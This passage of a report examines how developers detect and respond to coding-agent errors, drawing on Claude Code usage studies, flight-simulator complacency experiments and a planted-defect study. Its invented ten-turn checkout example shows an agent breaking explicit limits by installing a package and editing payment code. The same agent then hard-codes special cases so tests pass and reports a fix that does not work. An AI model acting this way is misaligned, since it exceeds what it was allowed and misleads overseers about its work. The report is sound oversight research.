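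Cues that worked on the agents of 2025 may now be less reliable. A ten-minute run was unusual when a typical job took less than a minute, but by the summer of 2026, some developers on Reddit were leaving agents to run for days. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that agents have improved since their study and may now handle context better.

Switching models can also change which sign matters most. In data from Meta, Nanda and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.2% of runs, compared with 18.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Opus got stuck in loops more often, in 3.6% of runs compared with 2.2%. A developer who switched from Sonnet to Opus would have had more reason to watch for loops and less reason to watch for failures to follow instructions.

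Some of the evidence has also become harder to see. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that hosted models such as Claude hide their reasoning or show only a summary. A supervisor who learned to spot trouble by reading an agent's full reasoning can't do that with these models.

### A session in ten turns

In another invented example, an online shop offers free delivery on orders over €50 before vouchers, but mistakenly charges postage when a voucher brings the price below €50. A developer asks an agent to fix this, changing only files in the checkout folder and adding no packages. The developer lets the session run for all ten turns, so the table also shows what stopping earlier would have prevented.

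| Turn | What happens | Cue | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the code and proposes changes to two checkout files. | None | Approve the plan |
| 2 | The agent edits the postage calculation. A test times out, then passes on a second run. | None, since one retry is normal | Continue |
| 3 | The developer asks for a test with a €60 basket and a €15 voucher. The agent writes it, and it fails. | None, since the test has exposed the fault | Continue |
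| 4 | The agent calculates postage before applying the voucher. The new test passes but a refund test fails. It reverses the order, and the results swap. | Faint sign of circling | Ask for the cause before any more edits |
| 5 | The agent blames a rounding error but prints no figures. | Claim without evidence | Ask for the price before and after rounding |
| 6 | The agent works for 14 minutes, although earlier turns took about two. It reverses the order of the steps several more times. | Long run and clear circling | Stop |
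| 7 | The software compacts the session. The developer says "continue", and the agent installs a package and edits the payment code. | Two broken limits | Stop at once and undo both changes |
| 8 | The developer objects. The agent removes the package but leaves its edit to the payment code. | A payment file is still on the list of changes | Undo the edit and restart |
| 9 | The agent adds a rule that makes postage free if the basket is exactly €60. All tests pass, and it reports that voucher orders now work. | Sudden success, and a broad claim based on one case | Try an amount that no test uses |
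| 10 | The developer reports that a trial order for €70 with a €30 voucher still incurred postage. The agent adds a rule for €70. | The same kind of false fix again | Restart with a different prompt |

Stopping at turn 4 would be premature, because trying two steps in a different order is ordinary debugging. By turn 6 a stop is justified, since the agent keeps getting the same two results and learns nothing new. The reason to stop is stronger at turn 7, and the supervisor doesn't need to wait for a repeat, because the agent has broken two explicit limits and its edit to the payment code could affect customers' money.

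A developer who had been waiting since turn 3 would find the false fix at turn 9 hard to catch, because they would see only passing tests and a clear report. Reading the changed lines would expose the special rule for €60, and a trial order for a different amount would show that the fault remained.

### Whether to redirect or restart

After stopping an agent, a developer can correct it in the same session or start a new one. Two developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found corrections inefficient and unreliable. One said that the agent "doesn't get back on track" even with the right context, so they preferred to stop it, update the prompt and start again. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 37% of respondents said they often restart sessions that have become too long or confused.

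One likely reason is that failed attempts stay in the context and make later attempts worse. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this effect mathematically. According to Gumaan, the model fits results from a standard set of coding tasks when the error rate is about seven times as high after a failure.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a similar decline in a conversation with GPT-4, an older chatbot. The first six turns of work on a program went well. Then a fix introduced a new bug, and each of the next three turns produced a different wrong result. The user gave up and asked for a summary to take to a new chat.

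A restart needs a changed prompt. Gumaan found that deleting a failed attempt and retrying from the identical context led to more repetition than any other method tested, because the model was back in the situation where it had first failed. Describing the failure in words, without reproducing the failed call, reduced the tendency to repeat it by about three-quarters. These results come from small models, but they suggest that the shop's developer could describe the conflict between the two tests in the new prompt and leave out the code the agent tried.

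When developers restart an agent, it loses what it has learned about the project. Of the 99 developers surveyed by Huang and colleagues, 29 kept long chats to preserve context. Corrections can also work well. In sessions where software built by Nanda and colleagues intervened only once, a language model judged that the agent had recovered in about 91% of cases. This figure may overstate how well corrections work, because it excludes sessions that needed more than one. Recovery also meant only that the agent dropped the misbehaviour and made progress over the next 15 steps, so the task may still have failed. A reasonable compromise is to correct the agent once and restart if the same problem returns.

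### Four shortcuts in review

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched agents at work, so they relied mainly on review. They often had more code than they could read closely and took shortcuts, of which the researchers identified four. The interviews can't show how many errors each shortcut let through.

Some developers judged the work by the agent's plan. A plan is much shorter than the code, and a developer who helped write the plan already knows what it should contain. One participant saw no need to follow the agent's intermediate steps. But this works only if the agent keeps to the plan, and Reddit users described agents that changed the criteria as they went. A developer can quickly catch some departures by comparing the list of changed files with the files named in the plan.

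Many participants treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests are quick to repeat, and a failure helps to locate the fault. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests were good enough. But they may not be, especially if the agent wrote them itself. In the shop example, every test passes at turn 9 because the only voucher test uses a €60 basket.

Others skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function in seconds, and close reading may not be realistic. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. Skimming works less well on code that looks plausible but is wrong. One interviewee checked that the agent's actions matched its stated reasoning, but an agent that has misunderstood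 the task can still act consistently with its reasoning.

Developers tended to trust the agent when the subject was new to them. One had to rely on the model for details of an unfamiliar software library. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that it "looked legit". Without such trust, a developer might have to learn the subject first or turn the work down. But trust is riskiest when the developer is least able to recognise a mistake. One participant gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. This can expose an error that only one makes, but both may make the same mistake.

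A developer can check unfamiliar work without understanding every line. Three of the developers Huang and colleagues observed were working outside their field. They didn't necessarily read the agent's code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tested what the program did. Two of them rejected software packages that the agent tried to install, and the third used a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs, to find faulty code.

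## What Claude Code records show about experienced users

Usage records offer evidence that interviews can't about how often experienced people step in and whether their sessions turn out better. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, can see far more of these records than outside researchers can, and it published two studies of them in 2026. One compares people by how much they have used the tool, and the other by how well they know the subject of their task.

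Outsiders can't check either analysis against the transcripts. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers didn't read the transcripts and instead worked with totals from sessions labelled by Claude models. Anthropic also sells the product it was studying, and evidence that experienced users supervise well supports the case for letting agents run more freely.

### From approving each step to interrupting

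Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code then asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

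People can trust an agent more and also interrupt it more, because interrupting is partly a substitute for approving each action. Suppose an agent is about to run a script on a shop's live database. A developer who approves each action can refuse the request without interrupting. With auto-approval, the script starts, so a developer who objects has to interrupt. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise and haven't necessarily stopped supervising.

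A rough calculation suggests that the change of setting isn't the whole story. Let $m$ be the percentage of turns that people interrupt when they approve each action, and $a$ the percentage under auto-approval. If neither rate changed with experience, and sessions of both kinds had similar numbers of turns, then

$$0.8m + 0.2a = 5 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6m + 0.4a = 9.$$

The solution is $m = 1$ and $a = 21$, so people would have to interrupt about 21 times as often under auto-approval. That is possible but seems like a lot. More likely, something else about experienced users or their work also raised the rate.

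The rise is also small in absolute terms. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of turns.

### Harder tasks, longer turns and the people who stay

Experienced users may simply attempt harder work. Anthropic raises this possibility in a footnote, and it is plausible because people in its data interrupted more often on more complex tasks. Comparing new and experienced users on the same kind of task would test it. The post reports no such comparison for interruptions, but a later Anthropic study made a similar one for success in ordinary chats with Claude.

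In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow type of task, and about 4 points after the researchers also adjusted for the model, the country and the kind of use. The choice of task therefore explained less than half of the difference in chats. The pattern could easily be different for interruptions of a coding agent.

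Experienced users may also interrupt more often because their turns are longer, which gives them more time to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption were the same in every minute, their turns would need to be about 1.8 times as long as beginners' to produce the rise from 5% to 9%. Across all users, the median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Neither figure separates beginners from experienced users, so they neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

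*AI Agent Autonomy*, the newsletter of a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports separate Claude Code data from jellyfishresearch. People were active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the very longest turns, compared with 9% of turns outside the longest tenth. These figures don't show whether people stepped in when they needed to, because someone who interrupted a two-hour turn at exactly the right moment would still count as barely involved. The data also don't distinguish interruptions from messages that add context.

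I would be a mistake to assume that everyone becomes like the 750-session users.

The study, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have favoured auto-approval and frequent interruptions from the start, while people with other habits used the tool less or stopped using it. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people from their tenth session to their 750th.

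Wu and colleagues provide some indirect support for this explanation. They asked developers how much autonomy they give agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. A single survey can't show whether these preferences last.

In the same survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the actions they approved, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. This casts some doubt on the idea that they make up for the added autonomy in other ways. They might still have watched more carefully and interrupted more, which this comparison didn't cover.

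Users don't always intervene more as they gain experience. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models and the product were also improving over those months, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience any better than the main one.

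Some of the rise in auto-approval also reflects the default setting, since new users had to change it before the agent could run freely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" since 14 August 2026. In this mode, software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, so the user sees far fewer approval requests. Many beginners therefore now start with a setup close to the one experienced users used to choose, and the 20% figure no longer describes them. They may also have to rely on interrupting the agent before they have learned when to do it.

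### What an interruption does and doesn't show

An interruption isn't always a response to an error. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason.

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
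| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The list covers only the common reasons. The last three account for 19% of interruptions, and none of them implies that the agent had gone off track. The first category is mixed, because a user may supply context that the agent could not have known.

Neither Anthropic study checked whether interruptions were warranted, so the records don't identify hits, misses or false alarms. If, for example, 6 of every 100 turns go off track, a beginner who interrupts five turns might catch three of them and stop two sound turns. An experienced user who interrupts nine might catch all six and stop three sound turns, which would be a real improvement, or might catch only the same three as the beginner and stop six sound turns. The usage records would look the same in both cases.

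### How often the agent stopped to ask

An agent can also bring a problem to its supervisor by stopping to ask. Anthropic reports that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%) and clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%).

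More questions on harder tasks would help if the agent asked them at the right moments, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong time. An agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask, so a supervisor can't assume the work is on track just because the agent hasn't asked anything.

In the public sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, by contrast, users interrupted more often than Claude Code asked questions. Claude Code asked questions in about 3% of turns, and the researchers were surprised that this was so much lower than Anthropic's figure. Definitions may explain part of the difference, since Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a special tool for asking questions, while Anthropic's categories include requests for passwords, test results and approval. The users also differ, since the public sessions come from developers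 who chose to publish their logs.

### Expertise and recovery from trouble

In June 2026, Anthropic published *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It excludes automated runs in which nobody converses with the agent. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each session, rated how much the user seemed to know about the task's subject, and judged whether the session had succeeded. The stricter measure of success, "verified success", depends partly on explicit confirmation in the transcript.

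| Outcome | Novices | Users with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Success after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Most of the gain in verified success comes by the intermediate level, and Anthropic concludes that deep specialization adds only a little beyond a working grasp of the subject. This suggests that learning the basics of an unfamiliar subject could be worth a supervisor's time, even if they never become an expert.

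The figures for troubled sessions are more relevant to detection, because recovering usually requires someone to see what went wrong. Experts succeeded in 15% of these sessions, which is nearly four times the rate for novices but still low. If no session counts as both successful and abandoned, nearly four in five troubled sessions were neither, for novices and experts alike. Many of those may have produced something useful without meeting the test for success.

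Abandoning a session isn't always a mistake, because restarting can work better than correcting the agent again. The study can't link an abandoned session to what the person did next.

Experts also seem to get stuck on harder problems. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance market, and the average for troubled sessions roughly doubled from the lowest level of expertise to the highest. Anthropic suggests that this may explain part of the gap in recovery, but harder problems would normally make recovery less likely, in which case the raw figures understate the experts' advantage.

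### Subject knowledge, occupation and practice with the tool

"Experienced" can mean having expertise in the task's domain, working in a coding occupation, or having used Claude Code many times. An accountant who asks an agent to build a depreciation calculator has domain expertise, even if they have never worked as a programmer. A professional programmer given the same task may not notice that the calculator applies the wrong accounting rule. Either of them could be new to Claude Code or have used it for many sessions.

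Occupation made less difference than domain expertise. Anthropic inferred users' occupations from their sessions. It found verified success in about 30% of sessions for people in software-related jobs and 26% for everyone else. Among sessions that added or changed code, the figures were 34% and 29%. When partial success was included, they were 89% and 88%.

Managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. They may be good at directing an agent, or they may just be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for, which would raise their rate even if their results were no better. Job titles are also a rough guide to programming proficiency, and a session counted as successful may still contain defects that nobody noticed.

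The February study measured practice with the tool by counting sessions. It found that habits differ between light and heavy users, but it doesn't establish that heavy users get better results. The evidence on results comes from the March report on chats, in which longer-standing users had an advantage of 3 to 5 points. That is much smaller than the gap between novices and intermediates in the June study, although the two studies covered different products and measured success differently. Anthropic also warns that it couldn't observe people who had signed up early and since left, perhaps because Claude hadn't worked well for them.

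Experienced users still need subject knowledge. For *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026), Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question 129 people who had registered for its courses, most of them regular users of AI. Sixty-two of them named something that made Claude's work hard to judge, most often a lack of expertise in the subject. The researchers had expected time pressure to come first. The volunteers described their own habits, so the interviews can't show how many errors they missed because they lacked expertise.

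### Why the link between expertise and correction is partly circular

The June study has a serious problem as evidence about detection. The model that rated expertise used three signals, including who corrected whom, so a user who corrects the agent is more likely to get a high rating, whatever they knew beforehand.

Suppose two developers know equally little about time zones, and their agents make the same mistake with a delivery date. One happens to check an affected order, notices the wrong date and tells the agent, while the other doesn't look. The first developer's session is more likely to succeed, and the correction also makes that developer look more expert. Across thousands of such pairs, expertise ratings would correlate with recovery even though the two developers in each pair knew the same amount.

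How sessions ended may also have influenced the rating model, since a user whose project works tends to look competent in hindsight. Anthropic checked its ratings against other usage data and against a stronger model, which agreed on most sessions. Their agreement doesn't solve this problem if both models treat corrections as a sign of expertise.

Baumann and colleagues use labels with a similar flaw, so their work can't serve as an independent check. They define one type of user, the "expert nitpicker", partly by precise technical corrections, so a user who knows a subject thoroughly but has nothing to correct may not qualify.

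Subject knowledge probably has some effect, since a person who doesn't know the right answer will often fail to recognise a wrong one. The June figures can't show how large that effect is. Measuring it would require testing people's knowledge before they start work and then giving them all an agent that makes the same errors.

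## Flight-simulator experiments on automation complacency

Lisanne Bainbridge's paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that automating a job can make the part that remains for people harder. It deals mainly with industrial plants, where an operator watches a computer run a process and takes over if something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, so the operator gets the cases that nobody could specify in advance, which are also the ones they have had the least chance to practise.

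An experienced operator adjusts a plant smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct the mistake. Bainbridge points out that an expert who has only been watching the plant run may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would never acquire.

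Taking over suddenly is even harder. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who steps in during an emergency has no time to do this, and needs more skill than usual because something is already wrong.

Bainbridge also cites earlier studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging which of the computer's decisions are wrong.

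Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in operator training. She draws on other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own. The half-hour limit may not apply directly to people supervising coding agents, because an agent's trace is full of activity.

### A simulated cockpit with known faults

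In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues at the Catholic University of America ran experiments in which they programmed the errors themselves, so they could tell which ones each person missed. You can't tell this from usage records of coding agents. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in total. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), appears to describe the first of these in more detail, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

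The participants had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to keep the two main tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges for malfunctions. A malfunction showed up as a pointer shifting away from the middle of its scale.

Software handled most of the gauge task. When it detected a malfunction, it turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it failed to detect one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. After a correct response, the pointer jumped back to the centre and held still for a moment. If the participant missed the malfunction, it went away after the 10 seconds.

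Each 10-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, and the groups differed in how many the software caught.

| Condition | Caught by the software, per block | Left for the person, per block |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |
| All groups, last two blocks | 0 | 16 |

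Every participant completed 12 blocks in four half-hour sessions. The researchers told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but warned that the software would miss some malfunctions, which they would have to catch.

Both groups had detected malfunctions at similarly high rates when they did the gauge task by hand. With the software running, the groups didn't differ significantly in the first block. In each of the next 11 blocks, people with variable automation caught significantly more of the malfunctions the software missed. Their detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. The 1993 paper also describes a substantial gap after about 20 minutes.

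In the last two blocks, the researchers switched the software's detection off completely. People who had worked with constant automation then improved but didn't catch up with the others.

Response times, joystick control and fuel management were similar between the groups, so the variable group didn't gain its advantage by responding more slowly or neglecting the other tasks. More surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether constant automation was right 87.5% or 56.25% of the time. That comparison is weak, since each subgroup had only six people if the groups were equal in size, but it suggests that the automation's consistency mattered more than its accuracy.

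A company that looks only at overall results can miss poor monitoring while the automation is working well. Suppose the software catches 14 of 16 malfunctions, and one operator catches 80% of the rest while another catches 30%. On average, the first operator and the software together catch 15.6 malfunctions, and the second operator and the software catch 14.6. If the software then fails completely, the first operator catches 12.8 of the 16 and the second catches 4.8.

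### Why other work matters

In the 1993 study, people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The malfunctions were therefore easy enough to see, and constant reliability reduced detection only when people had other work to do.

A separate study of 24 young adults in the 1992 report also supports this. In that study, people watched the gauges themselves while software took over one of their other tasks. They responded to malfunctions faster and seemed to catch more of them, though the second result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The benefit faded with practice, perhaps because the full set of tasks became easier to manage.

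In the same study, Parasuraman and colleagues planted small oddities in whichever task was automated and asked people afterwards what they had noticed. They avoided asking after every block so that people wouldn't start looking for oddities. People reported 50% of the oddities in the joystick task, 40% in the gauge task and 25% in fuel management, the most complicated of the three. These figures rely on memory and come from groups of six, so they are a rough indication of how little people notice about an automated task when nothing prompts them to look.

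### Why steady automation might lower detection

The researchers based their prediction on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. Automation that performs consistently gives them no reason to revise their view, but they are less likely to settle on one if its performance noticeably rises and falls.

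Detection under constant automation was low from the early blocks onward, which fits this explanation because it looks more like an early judgment than a slow decline in effort. But the experiment didn't measure what people believed about the software, so the explanation remains a guess. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, published in 2000, researchers knew when complacency occurs and that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent it, but the field as a whole had no strong psychological theory of why.

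A lack of feedback may also have contributed. A participant who wasn't looking at the gauges when the software failed probably never found out, so nothing contradicted the belief that it was working. But the lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation, because participants whose automation stayed at low reliability had seven chances per block to see it fail and still did poorly.

These findings don't justify making automation less reliable on purpose. Bainbridge considered artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting the system.

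### Losing track of the situation

A person can also keep watching and still be unprepared to act. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make or recommend decisions. They varied how much control people kept, from making every decision themselves to leaving the task to the program. People then had to navigate without the program after it failed.

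The researchers measured situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. People with low awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Full automation caused more trouble than partial automation, and partial automation more than working by hand. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because people shifted from active to passive processing of information. A person choosing a route works out why it is better than the alternatives, but can skip that step when a program makes the choice.

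The study measured how quickly people recovered from a failure, not whether they noticed a subtle one, so it is only indirect evidence about detection. It suggests that getting people to look at the screen isn't enough. A developer might read every line of an agent's trace and still not know why the agent chose one database design over another. If the agent then gets stuck, the developer has to reconstruct its reasoning before they can correct it usefully. A developer who chooses the design and leaves the agent to write the code might understand more, but the work would take somewhat longer.

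### Complacency and bias as problems of attention

Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey later brought this research together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They explain complacency as a result of limited attention. A person with several things to do tends to give the automated task less attention than the manual ones because it seems to need less. Automation bias involves a similar process when the person makes a decision.

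Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Automation bias can also affect teams, so adding a second reviewer doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught, especially if both reviewers start from the same automated summary.

The conclusion about instructions is consistent with the 1992 experiment, in which all participants had been told that the software would miss malfunctions. For the same reason, a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" probably does little to prevent complacency. Simple practice, however, means doing more of the same task, which differs from training that deliberately exposes people to automation failures.

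The finding about experts can be consistent with Anthropic's data, in which people who knew their subject recovered more often from trouble, because expertise and attention help at different points. A developer who knows that the shop's carrier doesn't deliver on 17 May can recognise a wrong date, but only if they open the order confirmation.

### When checking less is sensible

Some researchers object to the idea of complacency. Checking takes time away from other work, so a sensible person checks a reliable system less often. Anyone who doesn't check constantly will sometimes miss a failure, so a miss doesn't prove that the person was careless. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) argue that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", in a passage quoted by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance in *Complacency*.

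A simple model shows what sensible checking would look like in the simulator. Suppose that one glance takes in all four gauges and reveals any malfunction. Each glance costs $c$ in lost attention to the other tasks, and each miss costs $M$. Malfunctions that the software fails to catch occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per second and last $D = 10$ seconds. A person who glances every $T$ seconds, with $T$ at least 10, catches a share $D/T$ of them. The average cost per second is

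$$\frac{c}{T} + \lambda M\left(1 - \frac{D}{T}\right) = \lambda M + \frac{c - \lambda D M}{T}.$$

If $\lambda D M$ is greater than $c$, the person does best by glancing every 10 seconds, which catches every malfunction. If it is smaller, the person does best by never looking. With two uncaught malfunctions in 600 seconds, $\lambda D$ is 1/30, so looking is worthwhile if a miss is more than 30 times as bad as a glance. With seven, looking is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 9 times as bad.

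If misses are bad enough, the best strategy is the same for both levels of reliability. If a miss is as bad as the effort of 20 glances, a person should watch the less reliable software closely and ignore the more reliable software. They would then miss every failure of the more reliable software without being complacent in any meaningful sense. Real people can't time their glances perfectly, but the model shows that a detection rate means little unless we know how bad a miss is compared with the effort of a glance. The 1992 report doesn't specify how bad a miss is.

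*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004) applied a more detailed model of this kind to data from earlier experiments. The model's optimal strategy was also the same whatever the automation's reliability. People using automation with constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others, but improved over time. The paper argues that this is inconsistent with complacency, which is fair if complacency means growing neglect, but less persuasive if people checked too little at first and then only partly corrected the mistake.

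Two of the 1992 results are also hard to explain as efficient sampling. First, the variable group did better than both constant groups. It averaged 4.5 failures per block, so it should have fallen between them if people had set their checking by the average number of failures. Efficient sampling might still explain this, because a glance is worth more when reliability changes and it can also show whether the software is in a good or a bad period. Second, the constant groups still lagged during the last 20 minutes, when the software caught nothing and there were 16 malfunctions per block to find. The value of a glance doesn't easily explain that result. The constant groups probably checked too little, though the experiment can't show by how much.

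To distinguish complacency from efficient sampling, researchers would need to tell people the penalties for missing a failure and for checking, record every check, and compare how often people check with the optimal rate. They could then raise the failure rate or the penalty for a miss partway through. Unlike complacent people, those who sample efficiently will start checking more once the increase becomes apparent.

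Similarly, a developer supervising a coding agent may be using limited time well by reading one in five of its changes to a web page's wording but every script that touches the live database. Reading only one in five of those scripts would look more like complacency.

### From gauges to agents

The conditions that lowered detection in the simulator are common in work with agents. Developers often do something else while an agent runs, much as the participants managed fuel while the software monitored the gauges. An agent that handles small jobs well for weeks gives its supervisor a similar experience to that of the participants whose automation had constant reliability. A supervisor who accepts a defect that causes no visible error may not learn of it for months, so the miss doesn't teach them to look more carefully.

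The green light that stayed on during a failure also resembles an agent's report that all tests pass. In both cases, the reassuring signal comes from the system that failed, so a person has to look elsewhere to find the problem.

Some differences favour the supervisor of an agent. A missed malfunction in the simulator disappeared after 10 seconds, but a faulty line of code stays in the file, where the developer can find it later. A developer can also run the program to gather new evidence, while the participants could only watch the pointers.

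The most important difference is that an agent's open-ended work has no known normal state, which makes it harder to supervise than a gauge. Every participant could recognise a pointer that had moved from its normal position. But two good solutions to the same request may share hardly any code, so a supervisor can't detect an error just by noticing that something looks different. The excellent detection in the single-task condition may therefore not carry over to agents. Participants with no other tasks had time to look at the gauges, and looking was enough. A developer who gives an agent full attention still has to work out what correct behaviour would be and find a test that would expose a departure from it.

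Agents also explain themselves, which the simulator's software never did. When the software missed a malfunction, the only misleading information was a green light. An agent's wrong report can include a cause, an argument for the solution and a list of tests. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that Bainbridge's warnings still hold for AI and that using AI for cognitive tasks adds new difficulties, including that people find these systems hard to understand. Explanations could help with that if they pointed supervisors to evidence they could check. They could also strengthen automation bias, because a developer who has just read a convincing account of a bug has less reason to look for another cause.

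## An experiment with hidden defects in an agent's code

Faults are harder to see in code than in the flight simulator, where a person only had to look at the right gauge. Developers can look straight at a faulty line and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, an error that produces no failed test, error message or other visible warning. The researchers had planted every defect themselves, so they could count the misses and see at what point each person's checking had failed.

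The idea came from interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. Several had noticed only afterwards that they had been accepting work without evaluating it. One carried on until the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which, the user said, "snapped me out of it".

### Six tasks with planted errors

The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python. Each task was to produce one short function that a gym's booking system might need. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and run supplied checks. They had to get the checks to pass before moving on, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

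The participants did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one that passed the checks despite a silent defect, and one that visibly failed the checks, with a comment explaining why. The order varied between participants, but each person had the same order in both rounds. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. One silent-defect result is missing, which leaves 71.

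Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%), with large differences between tasks.

| Task | Silent defect | What reveals it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | A class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | A member who attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
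| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | Readings listed out of order | 4 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request that appears later in the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge tags that differ only in capitals | Separates them again while sorting | The tags "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
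| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

The 39% is an average over six particular errors, and a different six could have given a very different figure. The participants also had little to lose, and one said the tasks hadn't seemed to deserve much effort. That attitude is reasonable in a laboratory but would be a bad one when handling real members' bills. The study also doesn't report how often people raised false alarms about the correct solutions, so it can't provide a measure of sensitivity.

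### Where checking failed

Dissanayake and colleagues traced each case through the stages of checking, using participants' messages to the agent and the code they ran. When the meaning was unclear, they also used video from the participants' smart glasses.

| Stage | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| Some check beyond the supplied ones | 65 of 71 |
| A check relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
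| Evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognition of the defect | 30 |
| Resolution | 26 |

In six cases, the participant relied on the supplied checks alone. In another 23, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code. Five people tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. Five produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant, and four recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Two further defects were resolved without a targeted test, bringing the total resolved to 28. In at least one of those two cases, the participant read the code and corrected it by hand.

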